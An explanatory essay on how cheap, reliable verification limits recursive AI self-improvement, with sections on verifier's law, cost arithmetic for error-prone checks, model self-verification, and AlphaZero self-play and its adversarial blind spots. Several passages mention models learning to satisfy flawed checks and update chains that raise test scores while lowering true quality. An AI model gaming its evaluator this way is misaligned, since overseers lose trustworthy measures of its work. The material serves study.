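# Cheap verification as a condition for AI self-improvement

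## The claim and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could help build a better AI system, which could then help build a better one still. Each cycle produces candidates, such as new code, training methods or models. Most are not improvements, so the process needs a way to identify the ones that are. According to a common view in AI research, success depends on how easily candidates can be checked. In this view, improvement builds on itself where the check is automatic, fast and reliable, as in games, mathematics and programming, and stalls where quality is a matter of human judgment.

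Two proposals show the difference. One is a faster routine for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that take up most of the computation in a neural network. Within seconds, a program can run the routine, compare its results with those of the ordinary method and count the steps. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the engineer Philipp Schmid reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google system that rewrites programs and keeps the best-scoring versions, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the older method. The other proposal is a research direction, such as having a laboratory work on a different way of giving models long-term memory. No program can score that. Small experiments may mislead, because methods that work on small models can fail on large ones, and after two years of poor results the laboratory may still not know whether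 the idea or the team was at fault.

### The loop

The basic cycle is to propose a change, check it, keep it if it passes, and repeat. Autoresearch, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a simple example. An AI agent makes one change to the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes, and keeps the change only if the model's error on held-out text falls. It then repeats the process from the best code so far. In the run that Schmid describes, the agent carried out about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that transferred. These changes cut the time needed to train a model to the quality of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. About 97% of the experiments produced no such change, but the loop was still worthwhile because each unsuccessful one used only a few minutes of computing.

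The evaluator in such a loop is whatever does the scoring. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out that "better" always means better according to some evaluator, and they divide automatic evaluators into verifiers and judges. A verifier applies fixed rules, as a proof checker, a test suite or the rules of chess do. A judge is a language model or a learned scoring model that rates work for which no fixed rule exists, such as an essay or a research plan. Chen and colleagues reserve "verifier" for evaluators with guarantees of soundness, such as a proof checker, but most researchers also use the word for evaluators without them, such as a patchy test suite. Verification is cheap when it is automatic, fast, repeatable at scale and closely tied to real quality, so a fast, automatic test that measures the wrong thing does not count.

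"Self-improvement" can also mean several things. A loop may improve only an output, as when an agent edits a program until the tests pass but is no better at its next task. It may improve the model, or the tools and instructions around it, which helps with all later tasks. Or it may improve the process that makes models. AlphaEvolve did this when it made a piece of low-level code that Google uses to train its Gemini models 23% faster, which benefits every model later trained with that code. Improvements compound when each round makes the next one larger, faster or cheaper. This requires changes that persist, and it is most direct when they are changes to the model-making process. By Schmid's stricter standard, a loop is recursive only if the system also makes its own tests harder without learning to cheat them, and he knows of no public system that does.

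### Verifier's law

The best-known statement of the link between checking and progress is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, published in 2025 by the AI researcher Jason Wei. It starts from the observation that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to verify. A team may need years to write the code behind a large website, but any visitor can see whether the site works. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in five seconds, but finding out whether it is good for the general population would take years.

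Wei draws his law from this: the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties. The table applies them to three tasks: a geometry puzzle that Wei himself says has all five, the kind of code change that autoresearch tries, and a new research direction.

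| Property | Fit 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger one | A small change to training code | A new research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly; lower error is better | No; experts disagree |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes | Minutes | Months or years |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, with more processors | Barely; each trial occupies a team |
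| Low noise: the check tracks real quality | Yes | Partly; a gain in a short run may vanish in a long one | Poorly; a failure may be the idea's or the team's |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | Yes, by size | Yes, by error | Seldom, and only in hindsight |

A task's place in such a table can change. Wei notes that work done in advance can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases let a programmer check someone else's code without reading it line by line.

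The evidence for Wei's law is weaker than the word "law" suggests. His main support is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he adds that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore includes few hard-to-check tasks and provides little evidence about how AI performs on them. The law is also about success at a task, which is not enough to support a claim about self-improvement, because getting better at packing hexagons does not in itself make a system better at building AI.

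### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the classic argument for runaway self-improvement in his 1965 chapter *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats the chapter as the source of that concept. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The chapter opens with the assertion that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good inferred better machines directly from skill at design, without addressing how anyone would establish that a new design is better.

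*Gödel Machines*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), describes a hypothetical program built around a check on changes to its own code. The program contains a formal description of its hardware, its code, its environment and a utility function, which measures its expected future success and takes into account the resources used for computing. One part of the program searches for a proof that switching to a given new version now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds such a proof, the program makes the switch, which may replace the proof searcher as well. Leaving the code alone includes the option of continuing to search and switching later, so the proof also establishes that waiting for a better version is not worthwhile.

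Schmidhuber acknowledges that, because it requires this certainty, the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. Although checking a finished proof is trivial, finding one is not, and nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

Some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable, as Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, have shown. They study a gate, a program V that always reaches a decision on whether a new version q should replace the current version p. The gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. Let the goal be to output 1 on a fixed input, and let p output 0. Now write q so that it runs the gate on itself and does the reverse of what the verdict implies:

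- if V(p, q) = 1 (accept), q outputs 0;
- if V(p, q) = 0 (reject), q outputs 1.

A gate that accepts q accepts a non-improvement, and a gate that rejects q rejects a real improvement. So no gate can be both sound and complete, and not even a randomized gate can err at most a third of the time. The Gödel machine is sound but not complete.

Moser and colleagues concede that their result for gates is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide non-trivial questions about what other programs compute. The result describes a worst case, and a loop whose proposals do not depend on the gate's verdict may run well enough. Their result for ordinary practice is more troubling. If each test has a time limit and the list of proposals is finite, trying every proposal restores the guarantees that the search never returns a non-improvement and that it finds an improvement whenever the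 list contains one. But "improvement" now means a higher score on the time-limited test, and they construct a chain of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers true quality.

Karpathy brought the argument to a wider public in November 2025. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025) wrote that conventional software automates what people can specify, while AI automates what they can verify. On this view, AI can automate a task if it can practise it, which requires the task to be resettable (a new attempt can always start), efficient (many attempts are practical) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each one). By December he described training on automatically checkable rewards as the major new stage in building language models, in a passage that the developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes.

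### Three readings of the claim

The claim that AI self-improvement depends on cheap verification can mean any of three things, and each requires different evidence to settle.

The strongest version of the claim is that self-improvement cannot compound without cheap verification. Schmid comes close to this version, calling verification the bottleneck and observing that every convincing result so far has relied on a measure outside the system's control. A single clear case of self-improvement compounding under slow human judgment would refute it, and the history of science is the obvious place to look for one. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) also give a reason to doubt it in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*. They built MetaRSI-v1, a system that revises its own training data, its weights and the scaffold of prompts and tools around the model. They regard a field with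 only a partial verifier as a harder case of the same problem, provided the system cannot edit whatever defines success. They have not shown this, since all their experiments used test suites or answer keys.

Those experiments do show that cheap verification is not enough by itself. Tan and colleagues ran a mid-sized open model through five rounds of improvement on coding, science and mathematics benchmarks, with the same budget each time. The first round added 10.9 points on average, the second 7.2 and the fifth 1.4. Dividing each round's gain by the one before it gives the feedback factor, which averaged a little under 0.6 from the second round to the fifth. If the factor stays below one, the gains shrink toward zero. Tan and colleagues nevertheless speak of compounding, because in the second round an improver that the system had itself revised added 7.2 points, while the original improver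 added 4.9. The system did make its improver better, but not by enough to stop the decline in gains. The benchmarks' upper limit does not by itself explain that decline, since the model ended at an average of about 66 out of 100.

A more modest version of the claim is that slower checks make improvements compound more slowly, with no threshold at which compounding stops. Wei takes a similar view, attributing the faster pace of progress in the digital world than in the physical one to faster iteration. At five minutes a check, one machine can test 288 proposals a day, while a proposal that needs a year's trial gets one result a year. A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly also warns that verification could prove harder than training the models. But checking need not be the slowest step. Tan and colleagues argue that a loop's speed is limited by the work of describing the system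 again after each change, because a diagnosis of the old version no longer fits the new one. A researcher who proposes better ideas also needs fewer checks.

The remaining version of the claim is that gains extend only to domains that can be checked. Karpathy uses it to explain why language models advance quickly in mathematics and code and lag in creative and strategic work. Tan and colleagues state it most sharply in the first of their five proposed "laws": "Verification, not capability, sets the frontier". They counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields and placed each field on a five-rung ladder by how its results are checked. Rung 1 is executable tests and exact answers. Rungs 2 to 4 are simulation, reproduction of a reported result, and laboratory protocols that need an instrument, and rung 5 is an expert's rubric alone. Of the 55 loops, 53 were on rungs 1 to 3, and the higher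 a field's rung, the fewer loops it had (a rank correlation of −0.75). Tan and colleagues also tested whether model ability could explain this pattern, using the 17 fields that had a measure of it. The link with rung held when they controlled for ability (−0.67), but the link with ability fell to +0.45 and was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for rung.

Seventeen fields is a small sample, the same team assigned the rungs, and a correlation of 0.45 does not prove that ability is irrelevant. The count also reflects where researchers have built loops. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this in their explanation, which is that people build loops where closing them takes few resources. It is a separate question whether gains on checkable work spread to work that nobody can check. Karpathy allows for this possibility, writing that progress on unverifiable tasks has to come from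 generalization or from weaker means such as imitation.

Even if gains stay within tasks whose results can be checked, AI could keep improving itself as long as most AI research consists of such tasks. Much of it involves writing code whose results can be scored. Chen and colleagues doubt that all of the research can be checked this way, because even with a better verifier, someone has to choose what is worth evaluating before any check can run.

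## How checking turns guesses into gains, and what it costs

A loop that cannot tell in advance which of its proposals are good can still make progress by trying many and keeping those that pass a check. Suppose that a share p of the proposals is good, that each costs c to make and v to check, and that the check never errs. The loop then needs 1/p attempts on average to find a good proposal, and it pays for both the making and the checking every time. A confirmed success therefore costs

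(c + v) / p

Suppose one proposal in a hundred is good and each costs $1 to make. If checking a proposal costs one cent, each success costs $1.01 / 0.01 = $101. If checking costs $100, each success costs $101 / 0.01 = $10,100, even though the proposals are equally good.

The formula also shows where savings are possible. With the one-cent check, free checking would save only a dollar per success. With the $100 check, free proposals would lower the price per success only from $10,100 to $10,000, so an AI that only writes proposals faster would help little there. Better proposals help in both cases, but they save more when each trial is expensive. Raising p from 1% to 10% divides either price by ten, which saves about $91 with the one-cent check and $9,090 with the $100 check.

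The same arithmetic applies to time when attempts run one after another. Karpathy's autoresearch agent ran about 35 five-minute experiments, or roughly three hours of them, for each useful change it found.

In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), the mathematician John D. Cook gives the extreme example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible. Cook infers that an unreliable AI is acceptable where checking an answer is far easier than producing one. Easy checking is not enough in his example, however, if the guesses are random. A random guess at the two primes has almost no chance of being right, so p is close to zero and no reduction in v makes success practical.

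### When the check makes mistakes

Most checks sometimes accept bad proposals. Call the share of bad proposals that pass the false-positive rate, f, and assume for simplicity that every good proposal passes. The share of accepted proposals that are good is then

p / (p + (1 − p) f)

Let p and f both be 1%. Of 10,000 proposals, 100 are good and 9,900 are bad, and 99 of the bad ones pass. The loop accepts 199 proposals, of which only about half are good, even though the check rejects 99% of the bad ones. More attempts do not raise that share, because good and bad acceptances grow in proportion. If p falls to 0.1%, only about 9% of the proposals that the same check accepts are good. Such a fall is likely in a self-improvement loop if it uses up the easy improvements first.

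Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Each exercise comes with a few unit tests, which run the code on examples and compare the output with the right answer. Extended versions of both collections add many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues had models of different abilities write at least 200 solutions per HumanEval exercise and at least 50 per MBPP exercise. They treated the original tests as the check and the extended tests as the truth. In one false positive, the solution was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned each number into an integer. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

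Weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often. This limits how accurate a weak model can become by retrying until a solution passes. With unlimited attempts, its accuracy approaches the share of its passing solutions that are correct, which for many of the models was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues estimated that 58% of the exercises were easy for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with an 87% chance of a correct solution per attempt, and that 42% were hard, with a 13% chance. They also estimated that the tests accepted a quarter of wrong solutions. At these rates, 96% of passing solutions are right on the easy exercises, but only 37% on the hard ones (0.13 / (0.13 + 0.87 × 0.25)). Across all exercises, accuracy rises from 56% with one attempt to only about 72% with unlimited attempts.

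Their model also shows when to stop trying. Each rejection makes it more likely that the exercise is hard, and false positives are common on hard exercises. The table gives the chances at each attempt, assuming the tests rejected all earlier ones.

| Attempt | Exercise is hard | A correct solution passes | A wrong solution passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
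| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If accepting a wrong solution does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. In the experiments, when a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When the harm was greater, the best number could be zero. For some model families, the false-positive rate rose only slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this exception.

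The models were old and the exercises short, and much of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. Better tests or a better model would raise the ceiling, but any check that accepts some wrong answers imposes one. A proof checker does not, because it accepts no false proofs. Stroebl and colleagues expect the same problem when developers use a flawed check to select training data, though they did not test this. Training a model directly against a flawed score can do further damage, because the model may learn to produce whatever the check wrongly accepts.

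### When the model checks its own work

Where no test suite or proof checker exists, a cheap alternative is to have the model check its own answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how much this helps. A model answers each question many times, grades its answers and discards those with poor grades. The generation–verification gap is the resulting gain in average quality:

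gap = J(answers after filtering) − J(all answers)

Here J is the average score against the true answers, which the model does not see. The general definition also allows weighting answers by their grades instead of discarding any.

In their illustration, a model gives five answers to a word problem, three of them right. It accepts two of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 60% among all five answers to 66.7% among the three accepted, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. For a single question with accept-or-reject grading, the gap is positive only if the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. A model that accepts every answer has a gap of zero, however good its answers are.

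Song and colleagues measured the gap in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families of open models, using 128 answers to each question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the smallest models gained little or nothing from most ways of checking. Among the larger models, the gap showed no clear trend with size. When the Qwen-1.5 models graded their own answers out of ten, the gap was about 1 point at 1.8 billion parameters and 2.5 points at 72 billion, but it rose and fell between those sizes.

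A clearer pattern appeared in the relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In the same Qwen-1.5 models, it rose from 3% to 15%. Song and colleagues say this measure rises steadily with the computing used to train a model if the checking method is stable, although their figures for this family dip at 7 billion parameters.

The absolute gap does not grow because a larger model checks better but also makes errors that are harder to spot. Song and colleagues separated the two effects by having Qwen-2 models check one another. The 72-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of a half-billion-parameter model by 21.6 points but its own by only 2.3. When the small model checked the large one, the large model's accuracy fell by 3.1 points. So an evaluator that stays the same will tend to contribute less each round as the system it checks improves.

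Repeating the process soon brought little further gain. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on their own filtered answers, then repeated the cycle with the new models. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all model sizes tested. Some of the early gain in accuracy came only from learning to write answers in the required format.

The models also lost variety. A single attempt was more likely to be right than before, but a large batch of attempts was less likely to contain any right answer. False positives explain this, because a model that trains on wrong answers it accepted learns to repeat them. When Song and colleagues instead filtered a 7-billion-parameter model's answers by comparing them with the true answers, the loss of variety disappeared, but it remained when a 72-billion-parameter model checked them.

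Later work supports the general picture. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), self-trained models of about 12 billion parameters or more came closer than small ones to the results of training with true answers. The small models often changed correct answers into wrong ones. A 4-billion-parameter model taught itself to do better on logic puzzles with two or three characters who either always lie or always tell the truth, but without an answer key it could not progress to puzzles with six to eight. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that self-training levels off below what training with true answers achieves.

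Without an outside check, a model's revisions can add less and less, or continue without improving anything. Chen and colleagues describe the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over the rounds, but a single verification step in the third round restarted progress. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o kept rewriting its own prompt although no test had revealed a fault. About 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. One rewrite, described in its accompanying note as a "significant improvement", mostly replaced adjectives and section labels.

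How a model checks also matters. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi found in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* that leading models were remarkably weak checkers by default but could check accurately with better methods. One such method is to compare several answers, since the places where they differ help to locate errors.

### Facts and puzzles

The gap also depends on the task. Song and colleagues found almost no gap on Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed this by less than half a percentage point. They argue that recognizing the right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. For example, a model that does not know who won an election gains little from reconsidering its guess.

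Checking a small, completed sudoku grid is easy in principle, but most models could not do it well enough to improve. The largest Qwen-2 model was an exception, and filtering raised its accuracy from about 9% to 26%.

The finding on facts needs some qualification. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. The models learned to recognize a fact before they could recall it, and after training moved to other material, they still recognized it better than they recalled it. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both versions as true.

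Davidson and colleagues saw a similar difference between recognition and recall in GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model. Asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If it were equally good at judging its own answers, keeping only those it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%, since 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.06) = 0.87. But the researchers supplied the incorrect scores, and a model's own mistakes are answers it already rates as likely. The researchers did not test whether filtering the model's own answers would help. Even if it did, the model would only recover facts already in its training data.

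### Is checking really easier than producing?

People often generalize the asymmetry behind Wei's law into a rule that checking is easier than producing. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes that rule in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He traces it to the study of NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. But NP includes only problems that are easy to check, so studying it cannot establish that checking is easier in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

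One commenter replied that people who delegate work rarely have to judge arbitrary cases. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, a 12-inch pile is easy to approve, and anyone who receives a 6.0000001-inch pile can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a reviewer can send back any program that does not obviously stop.

Wentworth answered that this is less reassuring when something is searching for cases that will fool the checker. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure. The commenter replied that a claim about a specific security flaw is usually easy to confirm, so AI systems could search for flaws and people could check what they find. Another participant objected that confirming flaws one at a time never shows that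 none are left.

Much of this dispute depends on what the checker receives along with the proposal. One commenter's example of a task that is easier to do than to check is producing a semiprime, a number with exactly two prime factors. The producer only has to multiply two primes, but a checker who sees just the product must factor it. This is Cook's example in reverse, and checking becomes easy again if the two primes come with the number. Competition mathematics is similar. Yegon Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that checking an answer without the answer key is almost as hard as solving the problem.

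Another commenter also gave a formal reason why checking need never be harder than finding a solution. For a yes-or-no problem with a known method of finding proofs, a checker can ignore the proof it receives and run that method itself. This does not guarantee that checking is easier, however. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved that when the set of possible statements about a program is finite, finding correct statements and checking them are equivalent in terms of what is computable.

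A self-improvement loop can send back any proposal that doesn't come with a proof, a test or some other easy means of checking. It then loses the good proposals that have none. If only a fraction a of the good proposals comes in checkable form, a confirmed success costs (c + v) / (pa). If that fraction is one in ten, the $101 success from the start of this section costs $1,010. That may still be worth the money, but some valuable proposals have no checkable form at all. For example, nobody can attach a short proof to the claim that a new model design will work at a hundred times the size.

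### When one round's gain feeds the next

So far the arithmetic concerns a single round. Whether the rounds add up to something large depends on the feedback factor, g, the ratio of each round's gain to the one before. If the first gain is G and g stays the same, the total is G + gG + g²G and so on. With g below one, this sum approaches

G / (1 − g)

With a first gain of 10 points and g = 0.5, the later gains are 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and the total never exceeds 20. With g = 1.1, the later gains are 11, 12.1 and 13.3. The total is about 159 after ten rounds and about 11,600 after 50, though no real measure of ability could grow this way forever. Small differences in g also matter when it is just below one, since the limit on the total gain is 100 points at g = 0.9 and 1,000 at g = 0.99. If the gains in the experiment by Tan and colleagues kept shrinking at their average rate, all the rounds after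 the fifth would add only about two points in total.

Cheap checking has a less direct effect on g than the usual claim implies. Suppose that each round has a budget B and that each success adds s to the system's ability. The round then gains Bps / (c + v). If the budget and the costs stay the same, they cancel when one round's gain is divided by the previous one's, which leaves

g = (next round's p × s) / (this round's p × s)

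A check that costs a cent instead of $100 therefore makes every round 100 times as productive in the earlier example, but it leaves g unchanged, so the loop gets much further but still fades. A round can raise g only by giving the next round better proposals, a larger budget or cheaper trials. For example, when each check is a training run, faster training code makes trials cheaper. In this simple model, expensive checking alone does not rule out compounding, though it may make it too slow to matter.

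Errors in the check are a more serious obstacle. If a bad change that passes does as much harm as a good change does good, the average gain per proposal is proportional to p − (1 − p)f, which reaches zero when p falls to about f. A loop whose check passes 1% of bad proposals therefore stops making progress once only about 1% of its proposals are good, however few resources each check uses or how fast the earlier rounds went.

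A perfect check removes that obstacle but does not guarantee useful new material. In *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026), a language model writes small simulations of cause and effect, a program verifies them, and the accepted simulations supply training problems with exact answers. Performance kept improving over the range studied. But according to the paper, this is a single step of self-improvement, and the gains should run out once new simulations stop requiring new kinds of reasoning.

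*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) gives the quality of checking more weight. It uses a coefficient, κ, for how fast a system's ability changes as it improves itself. The paper puts κ near zero for ordinary language models and far above zero for AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, and it attributes the difference to the verification signal. But κ doesn't show whether successive gains are growing, as g does, and a system can improve very quickly for a time with g below one.

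## Self-play in board games and where it levels off

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two programs that Google's DeepMind published in 2017, are still the clearest examples of improvement under a perfect check. Both were given only the rules and learned by playing against themselves, starting from random moves. AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and AlphaZero used a more general version of the same method to learn chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

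### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a board position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The probabilities serve as a first guess at what to play.

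Before each training move, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The search favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that have seldom been tried. At the end of each line, the network estimates the value of the position, but if the game is over, the rules determine the result. The share of simulations that each move receives gives a second set of move probabilities, π, and AlphaZero draws its move from π.

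When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network estimated 0.2 for a player who went on to win, this term is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search, and the third penalizes large parameters. The next games use the updated network.

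The network can learn from the search because the search looks further ahead. Suppose the network assigns a 60% probability to capturing a pawn and 5% to a quiet defensive move. The search finds that the capture loses the queen a few moves later, and 700 of the 800 simulations go to the quiet move. Training then moves the network's probability for the quiet move from 5% towards 87.5%. When a similar position comes up, the network favours the quiet move from the start, and the search can spend its simulations on what happens afterwards. The search procedure never changes, but the moves it recommends improve because it starts from better guesses and averages better estimates.

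Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search. He trained AlphaZero-style programs on Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. On a nine-by-nine board, a program with ten times as much training played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

AlphaZero's training loop does not check whether a new network is better than the old one. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version took over the self-play games only after winning more than 55% of its games against the best earlier version. AlphaZero dropped this test and still won 60 of 100 Go games against an AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The two programs differed in other ways, so the match does not isolate the effect of dropping the test, but it shows that a loop can work without a check on each new version if it has a reliable check on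 each game.

That check is reliable only for the game as a whole. Every position in a won game is labeled +1, even those right after the winner made a mistake. Averaging over millions of games removes much of this noise, but this is practical only because scoring a finished game takes almost no computation.

### The training curves

Researchers measure playing strength in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win. A 200-point lead gives about 76%, and a 400-point lead about 91%.

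Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, always for 700,000 steps, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating the games.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Earlier program overtaken | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Lee |
| Time to overtake it | 4 hours | Under 2 hours | 8 hours |
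| Steps to overtake it | 300,000 | 110,000 | 165,000 |
| Final opponent (100 games) | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

In chess, the network went from random moves to surpassing Stockfish, a world-champion program, in 300,000 training steps. After another 400,000 steps, it scored 64% against Stockfish, which corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. The comparison is rough because the final match allowed a minute per move and the tests during training only a second. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in top-level chess, so part of the flattening in chess comes from the scale. In shogi, where draws are rare, the final lead over Elmo was about 400 points.

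AlphaGo Zero's progress slowed similarly. According to Discover magazine, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, within 36 hours. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) rates AlphaGo Lee at 3,739. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A second run, with a larger network, took 21 days to overtake AlphaGo Master, which DeepMind (2017) rated at about 4,800. That run reached 5,185 after 40 days, so the last 19 days added about 400 points, or about 20 a day.

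### Why the curves flatten

A game has a best possible way to play, and no program can improve beyond it. Jones tested this by training about 200 networks on Hex boards from three-by-three to nine-by-nine, sizes for which the program MoHex plays perfectly. Every training run made little progress at first, then improved steadily, then levelled off. The best networks on each board matched MoHex's strength but did not exceed it. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same in Connect Four, where their largest networks came within ten Elo points of a perfect solver.

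The plateau in Go probably doesn't mean that programs have reached perfect play. In Jones's experiments with Hex, the computing needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that held up to 19-by-19, the size of a Go board, perfect Hex would take about 280 million times as much computing as on a nine-by-nine board. This is a long extrapolation from a different game, but it suggests that a program may still be far from perfect when its curve flattens. AlphaGo Zero's second run also ended far above the first program it had beaten 100–0, so that victory didn't show that it had reached a ceiling.

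Network size is a more likely cause. Neumann and Gros trained more than 2,000 agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. With enough training, an agent's odds of beating a given opponent rose roughly in proportion to its number of parameters raised to the power 0.88, so a network twice the size of its opponent had about a 65% chance of winning. Each size had its own plateau, and larger networks also learned more from the same number of positions.

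For a fixed amount of computing, it was best to train a larger network and stop long before its improvement leveled off. Neumann and Gros point out that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero improved very little over a long final stretch of training. If their law carries over to chess, shogi and Go, those networks were up to 100 times too small for the computing used to train them. They caution that it may not, since these games are much larger and DeepMind used a different type of network.

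Even with the best network size, each further gain takes more computing. In Hex, a tenfold increase in computing added about 500 Elo points. If every round of training uses the same amount, the second round doubles the total computing used and adds about 150 points, the third adds 88 and the tenth only 23. The feedback factor, which is each gain divided by the one before, starts at about 0.6 and rises towards one without reaching it. Because the factor keeps rising, the total gain has no limit short of perfect play, unlike in a loop whose factor stays fixed below one, but further progress eventually requires too much computing to be practical.

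Whether the gains shrink at all depends on the scale. Elo is logarithmic, and Neumann and Gros also use a plain measure of strength, on which a player twice as strong as another wins two games for each one it loses. In Connect Four and Pentago, strength on this measure grew as computing to the power 0.55, so equal rounds still brought smaller and smaller gains. But they calculate that Jones's Hex results imply a power of about 1.3, which means each round adds more than the one before. A claim that self-improvement is speeding up or slowing down therefore means little without a stated measure of improvement.

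### Superhuman programs with blind spots

In the Elo system, if A beats B and B beats C, A should usually beat C. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a large exception in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learns by self-play. Their adversary started from random moves and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

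The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It played Go poorly enough that even amateurs could beat it. It lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole group, because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. More search helped KataGo somewhat, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

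The rules had scored all of KataGo's training games correctly, but a game's result corrects the network's judgment only of the kinds of positions that come up. If two copies of a program misjudge ring-shaped groups in the same way, neither is likely to exploit the other's mistake, so few games will correct it.

KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, and the program learned to withstand the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries that beat the improved versions. They also alternated between training attackers and defenders for nine rounds. The final defender beat almost every adversary it had already faced. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. A program built on a different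 type of network had the same weakness.

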